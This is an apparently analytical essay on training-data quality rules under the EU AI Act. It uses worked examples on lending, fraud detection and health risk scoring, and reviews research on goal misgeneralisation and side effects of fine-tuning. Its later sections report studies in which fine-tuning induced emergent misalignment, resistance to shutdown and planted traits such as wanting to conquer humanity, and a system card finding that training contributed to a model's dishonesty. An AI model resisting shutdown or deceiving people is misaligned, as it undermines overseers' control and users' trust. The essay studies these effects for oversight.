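The summary is meant largely to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights. It does not have to report how many errors a source contains or what the developer assumed the text represented. The Norwegian man whom ChatGPT falsely called a murderer could learn from such a summary which large websites OpenAI had scraped, but not why the model generated the story.

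### Measuring the quality of a dataset

Suppose a lender has ten past loans to train a model on. The lender records a default after three missed payments. An auditor checks the outcomes against bank statements.

| Loan | Home | Monthly income | Years in job | Outcome on file | Outcome after audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Town | €2,400 | 6 | Repaid | Repaid |
| 2 | Town | €3,100 | missing | Repaid | Repaid |
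| 3 | Town | €1,900 | 1 | Defaulted | Defaulted |
| 4 | Town | €2,700 | 4 | Repaid | Repaid |
| 5 | Town | missing | 2 | Defaulted | Repaid |
| 6 | Town | €3,500 | 9 | Repaid | Repaid |
| 7 | Town | €2,200 | 3 | Repaid | Repaid |
| 8 | Town | €2,000 | 1 | Defaulted | Defaulted |
| 9 | Rural | €1,800 | 5 | Repaid | Repaid |
| 10 | Rural | €2,100 | missing | Repaid | Repaid |

**Missing values.** The lender's file covers ten loans with four fields each, so it should contain 40 values. Three values, or 7.5 per cent, are missing, but each belongs to a different loan, so 30 per cent of the loans have incomplete records. A lender that wanted its data to look more complete would report the 7.5 per cent figure.

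**Label errors.** The label is the outcome that the model learns to predict. The auditor found one wrong label in ten, an error rate of 10 per cent. But the wrong label is one of the three recorded defaults, so a third of those defaults are false. This higher error rate matters more because the model has to learn to recognise defaults.

**Match with the target population.** Suppose 40 per cent of future loan applicants will live in rural areas, but only 20 per cent of the borrowers in the dataset do. The lender could correct for this by giving each rural loan a weight of 0.4/0.2 = 2 and each town loan a weight of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. With the corrected labels, the estimated default rate falls from 20 per cent to 15 per cent, because both rural borrowers repaid. But two loans are weak evidence. If a quarter of rural borrowers defaulted, there would be a 56 per cent chance (0.75 × 0.75) that two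 picked at random both repaid. Weighting corrects the proportions but adds no information about rural borrowers, so the lender needs data on more rural loans.

If the lender filled the gaps, corrected the label and collected records of enough rural loans to match its future applicants, it would have good evidence that the file records what happened to these borrowers and includes urban and rural borrowers in the right proportions. This matters because a model trained on the original file would have learned from a default that never happened.

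The lender would still not know whether its label measures what it is meant to measure. Perhaps the borrower with loan 8 missed three payments because an employer paid wages late, and later repaid everything. The label is correct by the lender's definition, but it does not show that the borrower could not afford the loan. The dataset also covers only people who received loans, not those the lender turned away. Mukundan and colleagues distinguish three problems: a record can be wrong, it can correctly record something other than what the developer wants to measure, or it can cover only a selected part of the population. Correcting labels solves only the first. Even a dataset with none of these problems would not determine which pattern a model learns from it.

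It is also unclear how closely anyone will check a provider's figures, because most providers of Annex III systems will assess their own compliance. Article 74 of the Act gives authorities access to the datasets themselves where they need it. *The Article 10 verification gap*, a post on a Commission discussion forum, therefore goes too far when it argues that authorities have no independent technical means of checking what a provider writes about its data. An inspector could recount the missing values in a few minutes, but would need the bank statements to find the false default.

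### Health spending as a measure of health need

A well-known example of an accurate label that measured the wrong thing comes from American hospitals. Many of them run programmes that give patients with complex health needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are limited, so hospitals use commercial software to choose patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used system.

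The software gave each patient a risk score. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients at or above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The software used insurance data, including age, sex, diagnoses, prescriptions and past costs, but not race. Its developer had trained it to predict the cost of each patient's care over the coming year.

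The researchers obtained the scores and medical records of 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White, covering 2013 to 2015, and compared the health of Black and White patients with the same score. If the score measured need, the two groups should have been about equally ill. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, 26 per cent more than the average of 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had worse results than White patients with the same score for blood pressure and diabetes control, among other measures.

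The software had nevertheless predicted costs well. At any score, Black and White patients later had roughly the same costs. The difference arose because Black patients received less care for the same level of illness, costing about $1,800 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The researchers discuss barriers such as poverty, transport and mistrust of doctors, as well as how doctors treat Black patients. The spending records were correct, but low spending could mean either good health or poor access to care.

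To estimate the effect on the programme, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients automatically identified from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

The researchers also trained new models on the same kinds of input and changed only the outcome they predicted. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when a model predicted total cost, and 26.7 per cent when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. This is the most useful result for judging data quality rules, because the improvement did not require correcting any records.

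The researchers contacted the developer, which confirmed the disparity in its own national data on about 3.7 million patients. Together they tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost. It reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at equal scores by 84 per cent. (A count of conditions is not a perfect measure of need either. Someone who rarely sees a doctor may have illnesses that nobody has diagnosed.)

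### Stating an assumption and justifying it

If Article 10 had applied to this software, the developer would have had to state an assumption such as "next year's spending represents a patient's need for care". Mukundan and colleagues cite Article 10(2)(d) as one of the provisions in which the AI Act already addresses validity, meaning whether the evidence supports how an output is interpreted and used. On this view, the Act covers part of the inference as well as the accuracy of the data.

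There is a good case for requiring assumptions to be written down, because a doctor or an inspector can then see when one is doubtful. Robodebt's averaging assumption was put into practice partly because the 2015 Cabinet proposal never mentioned it. The duty to look for bias might also have led the developer to compare equally scored patients by race, as Obermeyer and colleagues did. Providers need data on race or ethnicity to do that, and EU law restricts its use. Article 4a, which the Omnibus added in place of Article 10(5), lets them use it under strict safeguards to detect and correct bias when other data are not enough. It gives the same permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, so a hospital could run the comparison itself, though Article 4a does not oblige it to.

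But Article 10(2)(d) sets no test that the assumption must pass, so a developer could honestly state that it treats spending as a measure of illness and carry on as before. Annex IV helps a little by requiring a rationale, but a provider could offer a weak one, such as that spending data is cheap and widely available. In practice, the duty may also be read more narrowly, as the Spanish guide suggests. AESIA places Article 10(2)(d) under "information requirements", which it describes as establishing what information a system needs to achieve its objective. A developer could respond with a list of fields, without asking whether spending is a fair measure of illness.

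The requirement in Article 10(3) that data be relevant to the intended purpose is probably a better basis for challenging a bad measure, because data can fail it. Much then depends on how the provider defines the purpose. If the provider says that its software finds patients who need extra care, an authority can ask why spending is relevant evidence of need. If the provider says that the software forecasts costs, spending data is clearly relevant, and the doubtful step comes when hospital staff treat a cost forecast as a measure of need. The Act's accuracy requirement, in Article 15, might not expose the mistake either, since the software would have scored well in a test against actual spending.

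## How a model can learn the wrong rule from accurate data

Suppose the lender repairs its file of ten loans. It corrects the false default and fills the gaps: the borrowers with loans 2 and 10 had each spent three years in their jobs, and the borrower with loan 5 earned €2,300 a month. Every entry is now accurate, and the only defaults are loans 3 and 8. At least two rules fit all ten loans:

- People default if they have been in their job for less than two years.
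- People default if they live in a town and earn €2,000 a month or less.

A woman from a town then applies. She earns €1,900 a month and has worked for the same employer for eight years. The first rule predicts that she will repay, and the second predicts that she will default. The lender cannot tell which rule is right by checking its file again, because the file contains no mistakes.

A model trained on the file will still give her a score. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe in *Goal Misgeneralization* how two versions of a model, with different values for the adjustable numbers, can both do well on the training data but give different results for new cases. Which version the developer gets depends partly on two things unrelated to borrowers: chance, such as the random values the numbers start from, and the model's inductive biases, which are tendencies to pick up some patterns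 more readily than others.

Data on more loans could answer this question if some of the borrowers were low earners who lived in towns and had held their jobs for years. For other questions, more data of the same kind would not help.

### Explanations that more data cannot separate

Mukundan and colleagues set out the reason in a short piece of probability. Let O be everything the lender records, including whether each loan ended in default. Let Z be something it does not record, such as whether a borrower who missed three payments was really unable to afford the loan. The distribution p(o) describes how common each kind of record is. An account of the hidden facts, q(z|o), gives the probability of each hidden state for each kind of record. Together they make a complete model:

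p(o, z) = p(o) × q(z|o)

For any given record, the probabilities of the hidden states add up to 1, so summing the complete model over all values of z gives p(o), whichever q the lender chose. Every account of the hidden facts therefore predicts the same records, so the records provide no evidence for one account over another.

Suppose that 20,000 out of 100,000 loans end in default. Perhaps none of the defaulters could afford their loans, or perhaps half of them could but their employers paid them late. The lender would record 20,000 defaults in either case. With another million loan records, the lender could measure the default rate more precisely but still wouldn't know how many defaulters could afford their loans.

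The argument assumes that nothing restricts q, which is rarely true in practice. A lender knows something about how often employers pay late, and this rules out some explanations. Mukundan and colleagues accept that justified assumptions or a new kind of measurement can narrow the choice. In their example of an epidemic, the same number of reported cases could come from a few infections that doctors mostly detect or from many that they mostly miss. Testing a random sample of the population would help distinguish these possibilities, but counting more reported cases would not. They also warn that a training method may select one explanation because it is simpler, and that its simplicity is not evidence that it is true.

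The lender can still forecast missed payments accurately, but the forecast does not measure what people can afford. When the evidence leaves several possibilities open, Mukundan and colleagues would ask whether the proposed action is justified under all of them. Sending a reminder after three missed payments probably is, but if half of the defaulters could afford credit, the lender is not justified in telling other lenders that the borrower cannot.

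### Omitted variables

A model can also give a misleading weight to something it measures correctly, because it leaves out something else. Mukundan and colleagues use the example of a university that predicts students' performance from a standardised test. Suppose that performance Y depends on the test score X1 and on the quality of earlier schooling X2:

Y = α + β1X1 + β2X2 + ε

Here ε is an error that averages zero whatever the score and schooling. If the university has no data on schooling, it fits a straight line to the test scores alone. The slope of that line is the covariance of X1 and Y, a measure of how far they rise and fall together, divided by the variance of X1, a measure of how widely the scores spread. Substituting the equation for Y gives

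b1 = β1 + β2 × Cov(X1, X2) / Var(X1)

The last term is the part of schooling's effect that the test's slope includes. With β1 = 2, β2 = 3, a covariance of 0.5 and a variance of 1, the slope is 2 + 3 × 0.5 / 1 = 3.5.

Among students with equally good schooling, each extra point on the test is associated with 2 extra points at university. Among all students the figure is 3.5, because those with higher scores also tend to have gone to better schools. If the university knows only an applicant's test score, 3.5 is the right figure for its forecast. But using 3.5 would exaggerate the expected gap between two applicants from the same school.

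The figure is also a poor guide to how much a student can learn. A student from an under-resourced school may score badly partly because nobody taught her the material. If the university takes her score as a sign of limited ability and rejects her, it denies her the teaching that might have closed the gap. It could make this mistake even if every test score and university mark in its data were correct.

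Collecting data on schooling would solve the problem here, but adding variables does not always help, because controlling for some variables creates false associations. For example, if a college admits only excellent mathematicians and excellent musicians, its students with one talent will be less likely to have the other, even if the two are unrelated in the population. Mukundan and colleagues add that collecting more personal data needs its own justification.

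### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

Image recognition models may rely on useful but irrelevant information that no developer thought of as a variable. Mukundan and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Zech and colleagues of models that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. The models' performance varied between hospitals, and there was evidence that they could use information specific to a hospital. Machine learning researchers call this reliance on irrelevant information shortcut learning.

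A hypothetical example shows how well a shortcut can do. One hospital supplies 1,000 X-rays, of which 300 show pneumonia, and another supplies 1,000, of which 20 do. A model can tell which hospital an image came from but detects nothing else, so it gives every image from the first hospital a high score and every image from the second a low one. Given two patients picked at random, one with pneumonia and one without, the model would rank the one with pneumonia higher about 76 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. At a third hospital, it would do no better than chance because all the images would come from the same place.

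All 2,000 diagnoses in this example could be correct, and the usual test still would not reveal the shortcut. Developers commonly split a dataset at random and keep one part for testing. Both parts then contain data from the same two hospitals, so the shortcut works equally well in each.

A model may learn a shortcut even when the right rule is easy for it to learn. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) showed mathematically that simple classifiers could come to rely on a misleading feature, such as the background of a picture, even on tasks that were easy to learn correctly.

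### Goal misgeneralisation

AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, have found the same problem in systems that take actions. In reinforcement learning, a developer trains a system, called an agent, by rewarding it for good results. If the reward is badly chosen, the agent may learn something undesirable. But an agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, which is called goal misgeneralisation. This happens because several goals would have earned the same reward during training.

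The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs past obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave their agent 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, beside a wall. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, avoiding the obstacles as skilfully as before.

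Even then it was unclear whether the agent had learned "go right" or "go to the wall", since both rules would produce the same run. To tell these apart, the researchers let the agent pass through the wall. It reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time.

Another of their experiments has no obviously correct answer. They trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then put it in mazes containing a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent went for the gem 89 per cent of the time in 102 trials, excluding cases where it had to cross the line to reach the gem. The training could not establish whether the target was "yellow" or "line", because the two had always appeared together.

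Shah and colleagues extended the idea beyond reinforcement learning. They gave the language model Gopher ten worked examples of evaluating an arithmetic expression. Each expression contained two unknowns, and in each example the model asked for their values before answering. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns, but when given 6 + 2, which has none, it asked for the value of 6. The ten examples were all correct, but they fitted the rules "ask for what you need" and "always ask something first" equally well.

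Shah and colleagues use "goal" to mean only that the system's behaviour is consistent with pursuing something. They do not claim that the system represents a goal internally or desires one. The system's continued competence matters for oversight because an agent that runs smoothly to the wrong place is harder to recognise as broken than one that walks into walls. It may pass for a success until somebody moves the coin.

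### Broad effects of narrow fine-tuning

These experiments used small agents or a language model that is now old. More recent work concerns fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing language model further on a smaller dataset. One of the clearest cases involves Tülu 3, a language model whose developer, Ai2, published all its training data. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the data included about 250 questions with a false premise, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, with answers that correctly rejected the premise. The finished model also rejected true premises in questions with the same format, denying that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

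An auditor who checked those 250 answers against an encyclopaedia would have passed them all. But the answers fit both the rule "reject false claims about inventors" and the rule "reject any question about when someone invented something".

In that case the mistake stayed close to the subject of the training data, but such mistakes can spread much further. Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that fine-tuning a model on outdated names for birds led it to behave as if it were in the nineteenth century. They had earlier shown that training on insecure computer code could make a model behave badly on subjects unrelated to coding, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the effect as broad but uneven across test questions. Old bird names look harmless, unlike insecure code, though a reader might notice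 that a dataset of them is odd.

Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, looked for datasets that seem ordinary and harmless. They chose eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown, encouraging drunk driving and acting distressed. An automated search produced datasets of about 150 questions and answers, fine-tuned a small model on each, and tested whether the behaviour became more common. The search also favoured datasets that resembled normal training data and had effects that other AI models failed to predict. The search yielded 6,575 datasets. One consisted of everyday questions unrelated to distress, yet the model trained on it apologised repeatedly when criticised.

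The researchers then asked machine learning experts to read some of the datasets and predict their effects, which is close to what an inspector of training data would have to do. After excluding four people who failed an attention check, they had 168 predictions from 21 experts about 64 datasets. In 63 per cent of these predictions, the experts named a behaviour that the dataset induced. Random guessing would have scored 50 per cent, because many of the datasets induced several of the eight behaviours. A leading AI model scored 86 per cent, but it often answered "resisting shutdown", which was correct for two thirds of the datasets.

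Ye and colleagues searched for surprising datasets, so their results do not show how common such effects are in ordinary training. The increases in bad behaviour were often modest, and some disappeared when the researchers repeated the training. But 72 per cent of the datasets also produced the effects in all five other models they tried.

The cause of a side effect may also lie in data the model saw much earlier. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, invented characters who each had two unrelated traits. One, for example, was fascinated by quantum mechanics and wanted to conquer humanity. They trained two models on 1,000 documents about each character, mixed with ordinary web text, and saw almost no change in behaviour. They then fine-tuned the models on 1,000 questions and answers showing only the first trait, such as the interest in quantum mechanics. The second trait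 appeared in between 23 and 93 per cent of responses, depending on the character and model. Without the earlier documents, the same fine-tuning did not produce the second trait.

The link was fairly specific. One of the models spoke of conquering humanity in 10 per cent of responses when the researchers fine-tuned it on an interest in chemistry instead, and never did when they fine-tuned it on an interest in artificial intelligence. The two traits did not have to appear in the same document. One set of documents described a character who explained science like a rubber duck and discouraged friendships, and another described a character who discouraged friendships and recommended whisky. After the researchers fine-tuned the model on the rubber-duck style alone, it recommended whisky in 64 per cent of responses.

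Hahm and colleagues planted these links and measured each trait with only ten test questions, so the percentages are weak evidence about commercial models. But the results do show that an inspector could learn very little about the effect of a quantum mechanics fine-tuning dataset by reading it, because that effect depended on documents that were not in the dataset.

Something similar happened with a commercial model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, the company trained the previous version, Opus 4.7, in business skills and in dealing with hostile AI agents, and later found that this training had contributed to dishonesty.

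### Traits passed through filtered data

Alex Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that removing every example that mentions an unwanted trait can fail to prevent such effects. They instructed a "teacher" model to love a particular animal and then had it continue sequences of random numbers. They discarded any output that was not a correctly formatted list of numbers and used the rest to fine-tune a "student", a copy of the same original model without the instruction. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes named the teacher's. They called this effect subliminal learning.

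Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with 10,000 lists of numbers for each animal. The original model mentioned a wolf in 8.9 per cent of its answers about favourite animals. After fine-tuning on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, it did so in up to 50.4 per cent of answers when the researchers trained and tested it with its default opening instruction, and up to 97.9 per cent when they trained and tested it with an instruction that called it ChatGPT.

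A list of three-digit numbers contains no claim that could be inaccurate, and the filter worked as intended. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of how the preference still reaches the student. The instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it produces. A student trained to reproduce those numbers develops a similar shift, and if the student is a copy of the same model, that shift also makes it prefer cats. When the researchers removed the direction from the teacher while it generated numbers, nearly all of the effect disappeared. Their account would also explain why the trait generally does not pass between different models, which represent concepts differently.

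The effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small addition to the model and leaves the original weights unchanged. The effect vanished when they trained all the model's weights, and Blank and colleagues also found it only with LoRA. It also depended on the wording of the test. When Nief and colleagues trained the wolf student with the default opening instruction but left that instruction out of the test, the 50.4 per cent fell to 12.9 per cent. Demonstrations also usually need tens of thousands of examples, according to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026).

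It is uncertain how far these limits apply to commercial models. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in OpenAI models that they fine-tuned through the company's own service, but OpenAI does not disclose the details of its fine-tuning method. The experiments are stronger evidence that a content filter alone is not enough than that the danger is widespread.

### Data that separate the rules

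Better data can remove a wrong rule, sometimes with only a small change. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of CoinRun's training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for the coin, and more random levels helped further. Shah and colleagues found a similar effect in a game where an agent collects apples and picks up shields against monsters. An agent trained on games of 25 steps kept collecting shields after all the monsters were gone, because it had rarely experienced a world without monsters. Training on games of 100 steps prevented this.

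The new data may not need labels. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent learned to pursue the coin when it continued training on levels with the coin in new places, without any information about rewards on those levels.

Murray and colleagues fixed the lightning-rod problem in two ways. They removed some of the 250 rebuttals, and they added examples that answered questions about real inventions. Each change made their test models less likely to reject true claims. Every version still rejected more than 90 per cent of false claims, so the models kept the behaviour the developers wanted.

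Removing data can make a model perform worse, however. Anthropic left the business training out of Opus 4.8, and the dishonest behaviour did not recur in a simulated vending business. But the model did worse at the business, because it fell for more scams and negotiated worse deals.

These successes give some support to data quality rules. Article 10(4) of the AI Act requires training data to reflect the setting where a system will operate, so a CoinRun developer who followed it would have had to include levels with the coin in other places if the game would be played on such levels. But the useful additions were cases in which the right and wrong rules gave different answers, not simply more data or data with fewer errors. The researchers could choose these cases because they already knew or suspected what the wrong rule was. Hahm and colleagues could likewise suppress an unwanted trait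 in advance only because they knew which trait to remove.

The lender would need to think of both rules, and then find loans to low earners who lived in towns and had been in their jobs for years. If its model has learned the second rule, the lender will refuse those applicants, so its records will never contain the loans that could prove the rule wrong.

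## Testing outputs for accuracy

The lender could instead count how often its forecasts come true, without searching its file or its model for flaws. This test requires only a list of forecasts and a list of what happened, so an inspector can use it on a one-line formula or on a neural network that nobody understands. It can also reveal errors from any earlier step, because bad records and bad rules both tend to produce wrong forecasts.

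### Article 15 and Recital 71

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, the provider must state in the instructions for use the level of accuracy and the measures it used. The article sets no minimum and does not say which measure to choose, leaving the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, a guide for engineers, notes that the Act does not clearly define these terms.

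Recital 71 of the GDPR covers similar ground. Recitals are the explanatory preamble to an EU law, and they guide its interpretation but create no duties by themselves. PANELFIT's *GDPR provisions* quotes Recital 71 as saying that a controller that profiles people should use "appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures", correct the factors that cause inaccuracies and minimise the risk of errors. This is one of the few passages in the GDPR that concern how conclusions are drawn as well as the data, but it doesn't explain what makes a procedure appropriate.

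### Measuring a fraud detector

Suppose a benefits agency receives 10,000 claims, of which 100 are fraudulent. Its detector flags 90 per cent of the fraudulent claims and 5 per cent of the honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Honest | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

The error rate is the share of all claims that the detector gets wrong, which is (495 + 10) / 10,000, or about 5 per cent, so the agency can truthfully say that its detector is right in about 95 per cent of cases. Sensitivity is the share of fraudulent claims that the detector catches, here 90 per cent. Positive predictive value is the share of flags that are correct, here only 90 / 585, or about 15 per cent. The other 85 per cent of the people flagged are honest.

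The flags are mostly wrong because honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones by 99 to 1, so 5 per cent of the honest claims is a much larger number than 90 per cent of the fraudulent ones. If s is the sensitivity, f the share of honest claims wrongly flagged and p the share of claims that are fraudulent, then

positive predictive value = s × p / (s × p + f × (1 − p)).

If 10 per cent of claims were fraudulent instead of 1 per cent, the same detector would correctly flag 900 claims and wrongly flag 450, so two thirds of its flags would be correct. An agency therefore can't assume that the share of correct flags found in another country or for another benefit will hold for its own claims.

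The error rate can also make a useless system look good. A detector that never flagged anyone would be right about 99 per cent of these claims. It would have a lower error rate than the real detector but catch no fraud.

Which measure matters depends on what the agency does with a flag. If a clerk only looks at a payslip already on file, 495 needless checks may be acceptable to find 90 frauds. If the agency stops payments to everyone flagged, 495 honest people lose their income. For half the flags to be correct without missing any more fraud, the detector could flag at most 90 honest claims, less than 1 per cent of all honest claims. The agency could not work out these figures from a provider's declaration of "95 per cent accuracy".

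### Calibrated risks

Many systems give a probability instead of a flag. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match the observed frequencies. If a calibrated model gives each of 1,000 people a 20 per cent risk of default, we would expect about 200 of them to default.

The accuracy of a risk forecast can only be checked for a group. If one applicant is given a 20 per cent risk of default, neither repayment nor default contradicts the forecast, because it implies that about 80 per cent of such applicants will repay and the rest will default. She might show that the lender used the wrong salary, or that the model's forecasts fail for many people, but she cannot show that a calibrated 20 per cent forecast was inaccurate for her, even if she repays on time.

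Calibration also does not establish that 20 per cent was the only correct figure for the woman from a town who earns €1,900 a month and has had the same job for eight years. Suppose 1,000 people like the lender's usual applicants take out loans and 200 default. One model sorts them by time in their job. Of the 500 with at least two years in their jobs, 50 default, so it gives her a risk of 10 per cent. Another model sorts them by home and income. Of the 500 low earners who live in towns, 150 default, so it gives her 30 per cent. A third model uses both facts and finds that 35 of the 250 people who share them default, so it gives her 14 per cent. All three models can be perfectly calibrated. Philosophers call the choice between such groups the reference class problem.

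Calibration can also conflict with other ideas of fairness. Mukundan and colleagues cite a 2017 theorem by Kleinberg and colleagues on this conflict. If two groups default at different rates, a score calibrated within each group cannot equalize both the average score of defaulters and the average score of repayers across the groups, except in special cases such as perfect prediction.

Suppose a calibrated model gives 800 of 1,000 town applicants a 30 per cent risk of default and the other 200 a 10 per cent risk. Among 1,000 rural applicants, it gives 200 a 30 per cent risk and 800 a 10 per cent risk. The 740 town applicants who repay have an average risk score of about 25 per cent, almost twice the average of about 13 per cent for the 860 rural applicants who repay, even though the model's probabilities are correct for both groups.

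### Reliable methods that nobody can explain

Despite these complications, there is a good case for judging a system by its results. Reliabilism, a theory in philosophy, holds that people are justified in trusting their eyesight, even if they don't know how the retina works, because eyesight reliably produces true beliefs. Durán (2025) extends the theory to algorithms in *Beyond transparency*. On his account, a person is justified in believing an output if it came from a reliable algorithm, meaning one that tends to produce true outputs, even if nobody can trace how it reached this one.

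Durán's example is BenevolentAI, a system that identified the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Someone who demands transparency would want to follow the links between drugs, genes and the virus that led the system to its answer. Durán would instead ask whether its developers and users had built, tested and used it in ways that make such systems reliable. If he is right, an overseer can approve a useful model without first explaining it, which is difficult.

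Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and doctors can see it in photographs of the eye. Mukundan and colleagues describe a 2016 study in which Gulshan and colleagues tested a system that detects cases serious enough to refer to a specialist. Measured against the judgement of ophthalmologists, the system correctly identified a high share of patients with such cases (sensitivity) and correctly cleared a high share of patients without them (specificity).

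Mukundan and colleagues, who are generally sceptical of accuracy scores, accept this as good evidence for the specific task. The condition has a clinical definition and leaves visible signs on the retina, so there is a biological reason to expect a photograph to reveal it. Doctors can also grade every photograph in the test, whatever the system concluded about it. A hospital would still need to check the system with its own cameras and patients, and to check it again before using it to guide treatment.

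A randomised trial can go further by comparing patients whose doctors use a system with those whose doctors don't. It can show that using the system improves health, even if no one has explained how the model works. Mukundan and colleagues accept this too, but they point out that the trial tests the model together with its doctors and their routines. If the doctors corrected many of the model's mistakes, the result does not show that the model would be safe on its own.

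Durán does not think a high score is enough. In 2016, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 ID photos to tell convicted or wanted people from people with no convictions. It scored 0.954 on a common measure of ranking, which means that, given one photo from each group, it rated the convicted or wanted person as more likely to be a criminal about 95 per cent of the time. (Durán describes this as classifying 95 per cent of faces correctly, which is not quite the same.) To rule out memorisation of the photos, Wu and Zhang retrained the network with random labels, and its accuracy fell to 48 per cent.

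Durán still denies that anyone could justifiably believe from a man's face that he is a criminal. He points out that developers can produce high accuracy by choosing convenient data and settings, and that Ptolemy's astronomy made good predictions even though its account of how the planets move was wrong. Durán holds that reliability also depends on sound scientific practice and scrutiny by a community of experts.

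This is a sensible answer, but it gives up much of the simplicity of outcome testing. If an overseer rejects the face classifier despite its score because there is no scientific reason to expect faces to reveal crimes, they are examining the inference as well as the results. Reliabilism therefore supports using opaque models more than it supports relying on accuracy scores alone.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

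Filling in the table for the fraud detector requires knowing which of the 10,000 claims were fraudulent. A real agency might investigate only the 585 that the detector flagged. It would find 90 frauds and miss the other ten, and it could easily conclude that the detector catches every fraud. To estimate how many it missed, the agency would have to investigate some claims that the detector had not flagged. A random sample of 1,000 of these would contain about one fraud on average, so even this would give only a rough estimate.

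The gap is much larger in lending. Suppose a model predicts that 600 of 1,000 applicants will repay and 400 will default. The bank lends only to the 600, and 570 of them repay. It can report that 95 per cent of the forecasts it could check were correct. But the model was right about 970 applicants if all 400 rejected applicants would have defaulted, and about only 570 if all 400 would have repaid. Its overall accuracy could be anything from 57 to 97 per cent.

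The bank could narrow that range by lending to a random sample of the people its model would reject, accepting some losses to find out how many repay. For the same problem in hiring, Mukundan and colleagues suggest a supervised study of new applicants. Article 15 requires developers of systems that continue to learn after sale to reduce a related risk, that of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. A credit model that keeps learning from the bank's own loans could develop such a loop.

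Even complete outcome data may not measure what matters. Health spending, for example, is an imperfect measure of illness. Arrest records depend on where police patrol and whom they stop, as well as on who commits crimes. A model trained on any number of arrest records could predict arrests very well and still be a poor guide to who is dangerous.

### The gatecrasher paradox

Even if an agency overcame all these problems and 99 per cent of its flags were correct, it might still be wrong to punish someone because of a flag. Legal philosophers have debated a similar case, the gatecrasher paradox, since L. Jonathan Cohen presented it in 1977.

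*Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) uses a version in which 1,000 people attend an event at a stadium, but only ten bought tickets. John was there, and nothing else is known about him. The probability that he did not pay is 99 per cent, yet convicting him on that basis seems wrong. Convicting him on a video recording would seem fine, even if the recording were no more likely to be right than the statistics.

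Courts have shown the same reluctance. Smith's *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?* describes a Massachusetts case that began in 1941, when a bus forced a driver to swerve into a parked car. She could not identify the bus, but only one company ran a line on that street. A civil claim normally succeeds if it is more likely true than false, and hers was. The court still held that "mathematical chances" were not enough.

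Enoch and colleagues explain the difference by sensitivity. A belief is sensitive in their sense if the person would probably not have held it if it were false. This is unrelated to a detector's sensitivity, which is the share of frauds it catches. If John had bought a ticket, the attendance figures would have been practically the same, and a court that relied on them would still have convicted him, but a camera would probably not have filmed him climbing the fence.

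They do not think that courts should value sensitivity for its own sake. They ask readers to choose between two legal systems for their children. One convicts only on sensitive evidence, and the other relies on less respectable evidence but convicts fewer innocent people. Choosing the first, they argue, would be a kind of "fetishism" about knowledge. They distrust statistics for a practical reason. If a court will convict John because of what the crowd around him did, he gains nothing by buying a ticket, so the law gives him no incentive to obey it. Where incentives matter less, as in some decisions about allocating resources or taking precautions, they see little objection to relying on statistics.

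Smith thinks that sensitivity fails to separate the evidence a court may rely on from the evidence it may not. In one of Smith's examples, a witness correctly says that a Blue Bus Company bus caused an accident, but she has a grudge and would have blamed the company anyway. Her evidence is insensitive, yet a court that doesn't know about the grudge may reasonably accept it. Statistical evidence can also be sensitive. In another example, looters raid an electronics shop, and 100 people leave with televisions, only one of whom has paid. Police stop Joe, who has a television. If Joe stole it on impulse, he would otherwise have gone home without one, and the evidence against him would not exist. The court still should not convict him on the statistics alone. It also cannot tell whether the evidence is sensitive without first deciding whether Joe is guilty.

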